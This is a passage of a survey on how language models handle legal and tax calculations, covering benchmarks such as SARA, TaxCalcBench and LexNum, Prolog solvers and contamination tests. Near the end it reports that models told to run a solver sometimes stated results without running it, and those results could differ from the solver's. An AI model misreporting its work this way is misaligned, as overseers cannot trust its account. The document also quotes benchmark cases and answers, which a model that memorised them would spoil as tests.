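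*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) left out the 100 cases that ask for an amount because GPT-3 reasoned poorly with such large numbers. It tested GPT-3 on 100 of the yes-or-no cases instead, where the model's best score was 71%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Some of its mistakes did not involve numbers. In one case, GPT-3 correctly worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother but then applied the paragraph about parents instead of the one about stepparents.

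### A tax case from facts to amount

The following case is invented, but it resembles one that Xiao and Cai audited, the SARA case about Alice and her dependent father, Bob. The $2,000 exemption comes from SARA's statutes, but the other rules and figures are simplified.

In 2016, Alice earned $60,000. She was unmarried and supported Bob, who lived with her and earned $1,800. How much tax does Alice owe for 2016? Four rules apply:

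- A parent counts as a dependent only if the parent earned less than $2,000.
- An unmarried taxpayer deducts $4,000 from income, or $5,000 if a dependent parent lives with them.
- A taxpayer also deducts a $2,000 exemption for themselves and for each dependent, unless their income is above $250,000.
- The tax is 15% of the first $30,000 of taxable income and 28% of the rest.

| Step | Threshold or exception | Result |
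|---|---|---|
| Is Bob a dependent? | Threshold: $1,800 is below $2,000 | Yes |
| Basic deduction | Exception: a dependent parent lives with her | $5,000 |
| Exemptions | Threshold: her income is below $250,000 | 2 × $2,000 = $4,000 |
| Taxable income | None | $60,000 − $5,000 − $4,000 = $51,000 |
| Tax at the lower rate | Threshold: the first $30,000 | 15% × $30,000 = $4,500 |
| Tax at the higher rate | Threshold: the remaining $21,000 | 28% × $21,000 = $5,880 |
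| Total tax | None | $10,380 |

The arithmetic is easy, but the calculation is difficult because one fact can affect several steps. If Bob had earned $2,000, just $200 more, he would no longer be a dependent, so Alice would lose his exemption and the larger deduction. Her taxable income would rise to $54,000, and her tax would rise by $840 to $11,220.

A model that overlooked Bob would also answer $11,220. That is about 8% too high, so a scorer that accepts anything within roughly 10% would mark it correct. Some of the 87 to 91 answers that Xiao and Cai accepted may therefore contain a mistake like this. Jurayj and colleagues tested models on SARA's tax cases with and without a program to do the calculation, and they scored answers to the nearest dollar, under which this answer would be wrong.

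### Complete tax returns

Real returns involve many more steps. *TaxCalcBench* contains 51 invented US returns for the 2024 tax year, which cover fairly ordinary situations such as wages, self-employment, dividends and child tax credits. Column Tax, a tax software company, built the test from cases it uses to check its product. Its analysts wrote the returns by hand, and its tax engine, a conventional program, verified the answers.

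*TaxCalcBench* gives models all the information a taxpayer would enter into tax software and asks them to complete the main federal form. The prompt explains each line of that form but not the supporting forms, so a model has to rely on its training for those. The benchmark therefore tests knowledge of tax law as well as calculation, whereas SARA supplies the law.

Column Tax published its results in July 2025. Han and colleagues later tested newer models on returns for the 2025 tax year. The table gives the strict and lenient scores for whole returns and the strict score for single lines.

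| Model | Tax year | Whole returns | Whole returns, within $5 | Single lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2024 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2024 | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 2025 | 6% | 12% | 65% |
| GPT-6 | 2025 | 38% | 54% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with web search | 2025 | 48% | 64% | 84% |
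| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2025 | 64% | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-6 with web search | 2025 | 66% | 78% | 89% |

The scores for the two years aren't directly comparable. The 2024 set had only federal returns, while Han and colleagues say theirs also includes state returns, so the newer models may have improved more than the table shows. Small differences also mean little, because with about 50 returns, the gap between 38% and 40% is a single return.

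Web search helped GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 a great deal. A search can supply a current threshold or a missing form, but it doesn't do the arithmetic, so many of the mistakes the models made without it were probably about the law. But Column Tax put its test data online, and if that data includes the 2025 returns, the models could instead have found the answers there.

Models do much better on single lines than on whole returns because one wrong line makes the whole return wrong. The mistakes also tend to occur in the same returns. GPT-6 completed 38% of returns without a mistake, whereas an independent 83% chance of getting each line right would produce a correct 20-line return only about 2% of the time (0.83²⁰). Column Tax explains that a single mistake often makes the lines that depend on it wrong too, so a return can have many wrong lines but only one original error. Han and colleagues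 traced how the values on 26 tax forms depend on one another and found chains of up to 30 steps. GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in the longer chains.

Column Tax ran each return four times at every setting to test the models' consistency. The share of returns that a model got right on every attempt fell as the number of attempts rose, so some correct returns depended on luck. A taxpayer who ran a model four times might get at least one correct return but couldn't tell which one it was.

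More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4 improved from 8% to 27% when Column Tax let it reason for longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed between 28% and 32% at all five reasoning settings.

Column Tax has a commercial interest in these results, because it makes the kind of engine it says models can't yet replace. However, there is good evidence that its expected answers are right. Han and colleagues had GPT-6 write a program directly from the official forms and instructions for 2024, and the program's results matched those answers on every return.

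### Three types of error on tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* identifies three types of error: using another method where the law requires a tax table, miscalculating, and misjudging a taxpayer's eligibility. Eligibility errors were a particular problem with the child tax credit and the earned income tax credit (a benefit for people with low earnings), which both have complicated conditions.

The tax-table error is easy to miss because the model's method looks sensible. In one return, a taxpayer who qualifies as a head of household has a taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets:

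10% × $16,550 + 12% × $9,450 = $1,655 + $1,134 = $2,789.

The arithmetic is correct, but taxpayers with less than $100,000 of taxable income have to look up their tax in a printed table. The table gives the same tax, $2,792, to every head of household with an income from $26,000 up to $26,050. That is the tax on $26,025, the middle of the range:

10% × $16,550 + 12% × $9,475 = $1,655 + $1,137 = $2,792.

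The $3 difference hardly matters to the taxpayer, but it makes the return wrong. Column Tax says this error explains much of the gap between the strict scores and the scores that allow $5 either way. For the 2024 models, that gap was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. A court using an LLM judge might reasonably ignore a $3 difference, but it would still want to know that the model had used a method the law doesn't allow.

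### Compensation claims in China

*Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests calculations closer to an ordinary dispute between two parties. It introduces LexNum, a test built from Chinese court documents that covers economic compensation (which employers owe when some employment contracts end), workplace injuries and traffic accidents. GPT-4o turned each document into a question containing the facts and an answer containing the amount. Reviewers with legal training then checked the questions GPT-4o had marked as incomplete and a sample of the rest.

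The economic compensation questions resemble the severance case. The model has to work out how many months' pay the employee is due and whether a maximum applies. In other questions, it has to leave some amounts out. One asks only for death benefits, so the model shouldn't add the funeral allowance. Another asks what compulsory insurance will pay, which the law limits to 10,000 yuan.

LexNum has 743 test questions, scored by exact match.

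| Model | Economic compensation | Workplace injury | Traffic accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 82% | 64% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 73% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 59% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small version | 32% | 36% | 26% |
| Tailing, the best of seven legal models | 19% | 10% | 15% |

Traffic accidents were the hardest category for the three strongest models, perhaps because the order of the steps matters. Suppose a victim loses 100,000 yuan, compulsory insurance pays the first 20,000, and the driver is 70% responsible for the rest. The victim should receive 20,000 + 70% × 80,000 = 76,000 yuan. A model that applied the 70% to the whole loss would award 70,000, despite using the right percentage and multiplying correctly.

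The seven legal models did worst, despite their training on legal texts. Most were small, and they often failed at simple arithmetic. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably score higher. Even a perfect model might not reach 100%, because GPT-4o may have left out a fact that the court relied on.

*TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, provides less evidence about calculation than its description suggests. It includes 500 tax calculations, mostly drawn from exam guides and scored by exact match, and reports a combined score for these and a tax-planning task. ERNIE-3.5, one of the strongest of the 19 models overall, had a combined score of 0.17 out of 1, or 0.21 when the prompt included an example. The low scores may partly reflect the 200-token limit on answers, which left very little room for working. The models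 were also already old when the study appeared.

*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a "compensation computation" task, in which the model reads a court's findings and chooses which of more than 40 kinds of payment are relevant. The model doesn't have to calculate an amount. Answers are scored by F1, which falls if the model omits a payment or adds one that doesn't belong. In one case, the correct answer is a high-temperature allowance, economic compensation and overtime pay. A model that listed only the first two would score 0.8 on that case, but an award based on its answer would include no overtime pay. The task is a useful test of the first step in a compensation claim, but its scores don't measure whether the model could do the rest.

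### Arithmetic mistakes and mistakes about the law

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to sort models' mistakes by type. It gave the models written rules for airline baggage fees, trades between American basketball teams, and US income tax. It then distinguished between missing a rule, confusing it with a similar one, and applying the right rule but getting the arithmetic wrong.

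Redoing a model's calculation with the numbers and method it chose can distinguish arithmetic mistakes from other mistakes. If the result is the same, the model used the wrong number or rule. The table sorts examples from Zhou and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *TaxCalcBench* this way.

| What the model did | What it should have done | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated 24% of $146,144 as $35,094.56 | Written $35,074.56 | Arithmetic |
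| Calculated three months' pay at 7,076 yuan as 24,792 | Written 21,228 | Arithmetic |
| Divided an income of $28,125 by a poverty level of $15,060 | Used a poverty level of $14,580 | Wrong number |
| Used tax brackets for an income of $26,000 | Used the tax table | Wrong rule |
| Subtracted a $1,212 bank penalty from $1,222 of interest | Reported all the interest and entered the penalty on another form | Wrong rule |
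| Charged $200 for an overweight bag and $30 more because it was too large | Charged only the higher fee | Missed rule |
| Let a basketball team offer a player $12.8 million under one exception | Used a similar exception with a limit of $8.0 million | Confused rules |

Column Tax classifies the poverty-level mistake as a calculation error, but the model correctly divided $28,125 by $15,060 to get 186.75%. Column Tax also reports that most of the returns the models attempted contained some sort of calculation error. That category evidently includes mistakes about the law, so it doesn't measure how often models get the arithmetic wrong.

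The size of an error doesn't indicate its cause either. The bracket mistake changed the tax by $3, while the multiplication mistake added more than 3,000 yuan to an injured worker's pay. The same model then added the resulting 24,792 yuan to another payment of 35,280 yuan and got 48,984 instead of 60,072. This addition error was larger than the multiplication error, so the worker would have received too little.

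Zhou and colleagues also found that models most often missed rules that apply only in certain situations, such as a fee for oversized bags, and most often misapplied rules that combine several earlier results. A cap on weekly pay is the first kind of rule, since it affects only employees who earn more than the limit, and a rule for adding up a final award is the second kind.

Even a few such mistakes can make the final answer wrong. On the 100 hardest tax problems, GPT-4o used 91% of the rules it needed and correctly applied 94.5% of those, but it got no final answers right. Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the 2024 study, solved 119 of the 300 tax problems without an example to follow. Xiao and Cai's three models solved between 220 and 261, although part of the difference is because Xiao and Cai corrected the answer key.

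Nobody seems to have counted how many of the current models' errors are in arithmetic and how many are in law. The gains from web search suggest that law is the larger problem, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives that view some support. They trained two versions of a small model on the same LexNum questions. Both were rewarded for correct amounts and proper formatting, and the second was also rewarded for mentioning the relevant legal steps, such as liability and insurance. The second version averaged 57% on the test and the first 51%. The extra reward only checked for keywords and did nothing directly to improve arithmetic, so the second version probably did better because it considered steps that the first had skipped.

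Someone reviewing a model's award can find arithmetic mistakes more easily than mistakes in applying the rules. Checking the sums with a calculator would reveal the first two mistakes in the table. The sums in the other five are correct, so the reviewer would have to know the rules well enough to notice that the model had used the wrong poverty level or charged two baggage fees instead of one.

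## Does it help to let a program do the calculation?

Letting a program do the calculation usually helps, as long as the program encodes the law correctly. On SARA's 100 tax-amount cases, GPT-5 got 76 right when it answered directly and 86 when it only had to describe the facts to a program whose rules experts had written. When it had to write the rules too, it got only 53 right.

### How the work is divided

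The program is a symbolic solver, which applies formally written rules to formally written facts and always computes the same result from them. The language model reads the case and writes the facts in the solver's language, and the solver does the rest. In Prolog, the severance statute and the employee's case could look like this:

```
award(Person, Amount) :-
    dismissed(Person),
    months_worked(Person, Months),
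    weekly_pay(Person, Pay),
    already_paid(Person, Paid),
    Amount is max(0, (Months // 12) * min(Pay, 700) - Paid).

dismissed(employee).
months_worked(employee, 95).
weekly_pay(employee, 820).
already_paid(employee, 2000).
```

The first block is the rule, in which ":-" means "if" and "//" divides and drops the remainder. The last four lines are the facts. When a user asks for the award, the solver divides 95 months by 12 to get 7 complete years, takes the lower of $820 and $700, and returns 7 × $700 − $2,000 = $2,900.

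The solver can't wrongly count eight years or leave out the cap, because the rule determines both. But its result still depends on the facts the model gives it. If the model omits the last line, the solver can't satisfy the rule and returns no award, which at least reveals a problem. If the model writes 0 in that line instead of 2000, the solver returns $4,900 with no sign of an error.

Programs were applying legal rules long before language models existed. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog rules. Users typed in answers to the program's questions, and it determined whether someone was a British citizen. A language model can now supply those answers from an ordinary description of the case.

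### Results on SARA's tax cases

Jurayj and colleagues compared three methods. The model calculated the tax directly, wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts, or wrote only the facts in Prolog and used the expert-written rules that come with SARA. With the last method, it also received the five most similar cases, already translated into Prolog. A program that failed or ran out of time counted as an abstention.

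| Model | What the model does | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Writes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| o3 | Answers directly | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Writes facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Answers directly | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 |
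| GPT-4.1 | Writes facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 |

Writing the whole program helped o3 a great deal but not GPT-5, which abstained on a third of the cases. The answers GPT-5's programs produced were right 80% of the time (53 of 66), hardly better than its direct answers.

All three models did best with the expert-written rules. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from the rules and how much from the solved examples, since the models always received both. The examples were probably necessary, because the rules only work on facts written in one form. A model that wrote "salary" where the rules use "weekly_pay" would get no answer, even though its description of the case was correct.

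GPT-4.1 wrote facts as well as GPT-5 did, although it is much weaker at calculating. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, answered 74 cases correctly on its own, against 22 for V3, which isn't one. When the two models only wrote facts, V3 even overtook R1, with 78 cases right against 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may push a model to work out the steps itself, which Prolog would do anyway, instead of carefully copying the facts into the required form.

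Newer models gain less from the solver, but most still benefit. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between direct answers and expert-written rules on 96 of the tax-amount cases and on SARA's yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Tax amount, direct | Tax amount, solver | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
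| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 83% | 93% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 83% | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 88% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% | 95% | 87% |

The solver made every model worse at yes-or-no questions. Most of the loss came from questions that involve no numbers, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. Gemini 3 Pro answered 92% of these correctly without the solver and 80% with it. Translating such questions for the solver adds a chance of error and brings little benefit, because there is nothing to calculate. For amounts, the solver has another advantage, because its results fell less when Kordjamshidi and colleagues altered the numbers in the cases.

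### Abstaining when two answers disagree

A failed program is a crude signal, because many wrong programs run without failing. Jurayj and colleagues tested a stricter version that requires two matching attempts, which can catch some of these wrong programs. The table shows three ways of pairing GPT-4.1's attempts.

| Attempts that must agree | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were correct |
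|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and direct | 42 | 13 | 45 | 76% |
| Facts only and facts only | 81 | 5 | 14 | 94% |
| Direct and facts only | 47 | 0 | 53 | 100% |

Pairing a direct calculation with a translation for the solver removed every error. The two methods tend to fail in different places, so they seldom produce the same wrong figure, whereas two direct attempts can share a mistake.

But people would have had to handle 53 of the 100 cases. GPT-4.1 answered only 48 correctly on its own, so hardly any more than the other 47 could have passed the check, however good the solver's answers were. Using a weak method as a check is strict, but it also rejects many correct answers.

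A record without mistakes can be luck, as with a model's repeated runs. A system that is wrong on 6% of the answers it gives would still have about a 5% chance of giving 47 answers without a mistake.

### What the mistakes cost

A count of errors treats a $10 mistake like a $10,000 one. Jurayj and colleagues therefore estimated the average cost of each method per tax return, which they call its break-even price, because a company that paid for its system's mistakes would have to charge at least this much. Each return has one of four costs:

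- **Tax too high:** the full amount of the overstatement.
- **Tax too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is larger:** 20% of the understatement, which is the US penalty for a substantial understatement.
- **No answer:** the $270 charge for an abstention.
- **Anything else:** nothing.

For a taxpayer who really owes $20,000, this gives:

| System's answer | Error | Cost |
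|---|---|---|
| $23,000 | $3,000 too high | $3,000 |
| $20,000 | None | $0 |
| $16,000 | $4,000 too low | $0 |
| $14,000 | $6,000 too low | 20% × $6,000 = $1,200 |
| None | Abstained | $270 |

By this measure, a system that always abstains costs $270 per return. Direct answers cost more with both GPT-5 ($299) and o3 ($6,432), even though GPT-5 got three-quarters of the cases right, because a few very large mistakes outweighed everything else. When o3 wrote its own rules and facts, its cost fell to $47.

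A single attempt by GPT-5 with the expert-written rules had the lowest cost, $15.78. In their discussion, Jurayj and colleagues attribute this cost to a system that requires two matching attempts, but their results list that system at $29.28.

Most of the $15.78 comes from abstentions. Five abstentions at $270 each come to $1,350, or $13.50 per return over 100 returns. That leaves $2.28 per return, so the nine wrong answers cost only $228 in total. Requiring two matching attempts reduced the wrong answers from nine to six but raised abstentions from five to ten. The wrong answers still cost $228 in total, which suggests that the three eliminated errors had been counted as costing nothing. The measure therefore included the cost of the extra abstentions but not the benefit of fewer errors.

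This happens because the measure ignores modest understatements. A system that understated every tax bill by $1,000 would get every answer wrong, yet its measured cost would be zero. A real taxpayer would still owe the missing $1,000, possibly with interest, and would have to spend time correcting the error. The measure also assumes that the tax authority catches every substantial understatement and that nobody ever recovers an overpayment. It leaves out the cost of running the model, under $1 per question, and the much larger cost of having experts translate the statutes and example cases.

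The formula would be a poor measure for a dispute between two parties, because an amount that is too low immediately harms one of them. If an LLM judge awarded the dismissed employee nothing instead of $2,900, the formula would give a cost of $0.

### Writing the rules once

Jurayj and colleagues had the model write new rules for every case, unless it could use the experts' version. Another option is to have a model translate the law once, check the translation and use it for every later case.

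*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) tested this on the same 96 SARA cases with a system called SOLAR. OpenAI's o1 first converted the tax statutes into a fixed vocabulary, a set of logical rules and a function that calculates the tax. Other models then described each case in that vocabulary. In one case, Alice's husband has died and she keeps a home for their son. The model records those two facts, a solver applies the rules to classify her as a "surviving spouse", and the function applies the tax rates for married couples.

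Sadowski and Chudziak accepted any answer within 10% of the correct tax, so their scores aren't comparable with the exact ones above.

| Model | Answers directly | Writes code for each case | Uses SOLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning, average | 19% | 58% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 94% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 97% | 77% |

SOLAR greatly improved the results of the models without reasoning but made both reasoning models worse. A capable model may do better with the full statute than with a summary, especially if the summary has gaps. SOLAR's vocabulary, for instance, had no term for itemized deductions. In one case, Alice earned $33,408 and had four deductions totaling $9,582. The model recorded her income and that she was unmarried but had no way to record the deductions, so the system overstated her tax. In other cases, the model recorded that a couple was filing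 jointly but not who was married to whom, and the function needed that link to add their incomes together.

Han and colleagues provide much stronger evidence by testing the newest models on complete US tax returns. They had each model turn the official forms and instructions into a program with a separate function for every line. They ran the program on practice returns with known answers, and the model rewrote any function that gave the wrong value. They also tried ordinary debugging, in which the model revised the program from the test results without being told which lines were faulty. Finally, they scored the programs on returns that weren't used in the repairs.

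| Model | Answers directly | Program, first draft | Program, repaired line by line | Program, ordinary debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 55% | 73% | 93% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 63% | 85% | 95% |

Kimi K3 completed almost no returns correctly by itself, but it wrote a program that completed nearly all of them correctly. The comparison isn't exact because, judging by the percentages, the programs were tested on about 40 returns and the direct answers covered about 50, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

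These models therefore didn't need experts to write the rules for them, unlike GPT-5 in the SARA experiment, partly because they are better models. They also had practice returns that showed exactly where the program was wrong, and they were translating tax forms, which already break the law into small steps for ordinary taxpayers. A statute like the one on severance pay has no official worksheet, and a court would need correctly decided cases to test the program against.

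The pattern is similar for contracts. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, translated four commercial contracts into fixed programs and tested them on 400 simulated transactions. A small model chose the relevant clauses and supplied the facts. This system was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.2 when it reread the contract for each transaction. On a transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets, the scores were 98% and 46%. Both researchers work for the company that makes the system, and they chose the contracts, so the advantage might not be as large for other documents.

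Their analysis of the errors helps explain why a program is useful even to models that are good at arithmetic. When models read the contracts directly, almost none of their mistakes were in arithmetic, and 71% came from using the wrong value or condition, such as applying one weight band's rate to a shipment in another. A program avoids this by testing every condition in the same order every time. Sójka and Kowalczyk's own system made two errors, both from the small model, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out some of the facts.

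### When the program has the law wrong

A program applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one. When GPT-5.5 translated the 2024 tax forms into code for Han and colleagues, it got 91% of the lines right but only 35% of the returns. This was largely because the function that calculated refunds was faulty, so every taxpayer who was due a refund got the wrong result. A model that answers each case afresh would probably have made more varied mistakes. The program's advantage is that once somebody notices the error, correcting that one function corrects all of those returns.

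Test cases don't always reveal such errors. Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference version and found that seven could give different results. Opus had made the mistake in six. In the seventh, the reference version was wrong because it used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 given in the instructions. The test returns covered only about 73% of the alternative paths through the forms, so even a program with a perfect score may contain untested rules.

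SOLAR's rule for surviving spouses may be an example. As Sadowski and Chudziak describe it, the rule requires only that the taxpayer's spouse has died and that the taxpayer keeps a home for a dependent. The tax code also limits the status to the two years after the year of the death. Bob died in 2017 and the question was about 2019, so the answer was correct. If the rule has no time limit, the same program would still give Alice the married rates in 2025.

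Some translation errors come from the logic of the programming language. Prolog normally treats anything it can't prove as false. This is convenient for exceptions, since a person who hasn't been shown to fall under one usually doesn't. But Sergot and colleagues found that this default could reverse the rule on abandoned babies. The British Nationality Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a parent who qualifies the child for citizenship, unless someone shows otherwise. If nobody knows who the parents are, a simple Prolog version can't prove that either parent qualifies, so it treats both as unqualified and denies the baby citizenship. The researchers rewrote the rule to avoid this.

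A language model's translation errors can be just as hard to see. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which an early 2024 version of ChatGPT converted four legal statements into code. The researcher checked the output along the way but still overlooked three of its failures until writing the paper. The test was tiny and the model is old, but the researcher knew the method well and was looking for mistakes.

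*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors models make when they write both the rules and the facts into a program. The best score on 35 SARA tax cases, selected as especially hard, was 44%. Among the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt without worked examples, the paper attributed 52% of the errors to wrong facts, such as a taxpayer's filing status, 35% to wrong rules, and only 13% to arithmetic or thresholds. For questions about state housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from the wrong rule. Many of the faulty programs ran without crashing, so a system that abstains only when a program crashes would have issued their answers.

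### Terms that resist encoding

A solver can only use a condition once someone has decided whether it is true. The British Nationality Act requires some applicants to be "of good character" but doesn't define the phrase. Sergot and colleagues left such terms open, so that the program could give a conditional answer like "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This is accurate, but the reader still has to decide whether Peter is of good character.

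A language model can make that decision instead, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the model's judgment. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) tested this approach on a Dutch rule that lets an insolvency practitioner cancel certain transactions a debtor made before going bankrupt. The researchers wrote the rule as a program with help from legal experts. Language models supplied the dates and decided the vague points, including whether the transaction harmed creditors and whether the parties knew or ought to have known that it would.

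The system reached the right verdict in six or seven of ten cases, depending on the model. It did worst on questions about what the parties knew. Giving the models relevant past judgments didn't clearly improve the results, and in one case Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same judgment for opposite conclusions about harm to creditors. Ten cases is a very small test. Most of them came from a journal that publishes legally interesting decisions, so the system might do better on routine cases.

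In one of the ten, the program fixed one of the model's mistakes but not another. The model, from the French company Mistral, wrote that a 2005 transaction took place within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, which would have created a presumption that the parties knew about the harm. The program compared the dates and correctly rejected the presumption. The verdict was still wrong, because the model had found no other proof that the debtor knew. The court treated that knowledge as established because the other side hadn't properly disputed it.

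A solver can also be too strict for ordinary legal language. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether statements follow from clauses in real confidentiality agreements. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would say this includes spoken information, but in strict logic that follows only with the added premise that speaking is a form of disclosure, so the paper's answer key treats the question as open.

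Even against this strict answer key, the solver scored lower than the models did when they judged the same logical formulas themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the solver scored 74.5% and the model scored 83%. The models' translations often left out a premise. When that happened, the solver reported that the clause didn't settle the matter, while the models tended to supply the missing premise without saying so.

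Wang and colleagues told the models to get their answers by running the solver. All five sometimes reported a result without running it, and that result could differ from what the solver returned. Anyone who relies on this kind of system should therefore take the verdict from the solver's output, not from the model's account of it.

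## What happens when the numbers in a familiar test are changed?

Most models score lower when researchers change the numbers in a familiar test and recompute the answers. On yes-or-no tax questions that depend on numbers, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the figures in both the cases and the statute. When GPT-5 only had to describe the facts to a symbolic solver, its accuracy stayed at 95%. The researchers conclude that memory of the published test had inflated the original scores. This may well explain part of the fall, but the new questions may also be harder or contain errors.

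### How a test becomes familiar

SARA, the set of invented tax cases, has been free to download since 2020. The file for each tax-amount case contains both the facts and the answer, so a model trained on that file could memorize the answer without applying the statute.

OpenAI itself used SARA when it introduced GPT-4 in a livestream in March 2023. The presenter pasted in SARA's simplified statutes and one of its cases, word for word, as Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) describe in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* In that case, Alice and Bob file jointly and have incomes of $36,991 and $41,990 in 2018. After a standard deduction of $24,000, their taxable income is $54,981. GPT-4 calculated their tax as

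15% × $36,900 + 28% × $18,081 = $5,535.00 + $5,062.68 = $10,597.68.

This matches the $10,598 in SARA's file, but a real couple would have owed $6,216.72. SARA's statutes leave out the lower tax rates that applied from 2018.

GPT-4 could have either calculated the matching tax figure or remembered it. But when Blair-Stanek and colleagues put the missing rates back into the statute and changed nothing else, GPT-4 correctly answered $6,216.72. It was evidently using the statute it had been given, at least in this case. This correct answer wasn't typical, since GPT-4 came within a dollar of the right amount in only 31 of SARA's 100 tax-amount cases.

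### A quiz on the exact wording

Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data, so they look for indirect signs of contamination. Kordjamshidi and colleagues adapted a method that Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) introduced in *Data Contamination Quiz*. The model receives four versions of a test question with its answer and has to pick the one that appears in the published test. One is the original, and the other three replace a few words with synonyms. A fifth option is "none of the provided options".

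In one SARA example, some versions have "no other taxpayer" and others have "no additional taxpayer", and an amount is either "equal" or "equivalent" to $0. A model that has never seen the original has little basis for choosing between the versions.

Models also tend to favor certain positions in a list, whatever the options contain. To correct for this, the researchers first give the model a quiz with four paraphrases and no original. They then put the original only in positions that the model chose less often than chance. Finally, they adjust for lucky choices:

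κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is how often the model picks the original, and *pₑ* is how often it picked the same position when the original was absent. If a model picks the original 60% of the time but chose that position 10% of the time anyway, the estimate is (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 56%.

Golchin and Surdeanu checked the quiz by deliberately training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on test questions. The quiz estimated contamination at 0% to 5% when the models had seen none of its questions, and at 66% to 87% when they had seen all of them. In this check, it therefore produced few false positives but underestimated heavy contamination.

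For SARA, the estimates ranged from about 25% for GPT-4o to about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. Small differences between models mean little, because the estimate for a single model, GPT-5.2, was about 64% at its low setting and 67% at medium.

A capable model might also recognize the original because the paraphrases sound slightly unnatural, and correcting for position doesn't remove this advantage. Kordjamshidi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the paraphrases and told it to avoid conspicuous words. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used an earlier version of the quiz, warns that bad paraphrases can distort the estimates. Golchin and Surdeanu's check is reassuring about GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but newer models may be better at spotting machine-written paraphrases.

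The quiz can also miss contamination, because it tests only for exact wording. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model may learn test questions from online discussions that rephrase them, or from text written by another model.

### Changing the cases and the statute

A model can recognize a question without relying on memory to answer it. To test more directly whether models rely on memory, Kordjamshidi and colleagues created SARA+, which consists of altered versions of SARA. They had GPT-5.2 change the numbers in the cases by up to 30%, the numbers in the statute, or both. They made the same changes in the Prolog versions of the cases and rules, then ran the program to get the new answers. They checked the new rules and some of the new cases by hand.

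Even a modest change to a number can affect which rules apply. In the earlier invented case, Alice's tax rises from $10,380 to $11,220 if her father, Bob, earns too much to count as her dependent. Raising his $1,800 earnings by 30% would disqualify him, and so would lowering the statute's $2,000 limit to $1,700. A model that repeated a memorized answer that Bob is a dependent would get both versions wrong.

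For yes-or-no questions without numbers, the researchers only reworded the cases, so the correct answers stayed the same. The table shows the results for GPT-5 and the average for all 12 models tested.

| Questions | What changed | GPT-5, direct | GPT-5, solver | All models, direct | All models, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with numbers | Nothing | 98% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| | Cases | 85% | 95% | 83% | 95% |
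| | Statute | 85% | 95% | 83% | 94% |
| | Both | 73% | 95% | 78% | 92% |
| Exact tax amount | Nothing | 80% | 83% | 58% | 83% |
| | Cases | 76% | 89% | 53% | 79% |
| | Statute | 77% | 89% | 56% | 80% |
| | Both | 74% | 89% | 50% | 80% |
| Yes or no, without numbers | Nothing | 90% | 81% | 89% | 79% |
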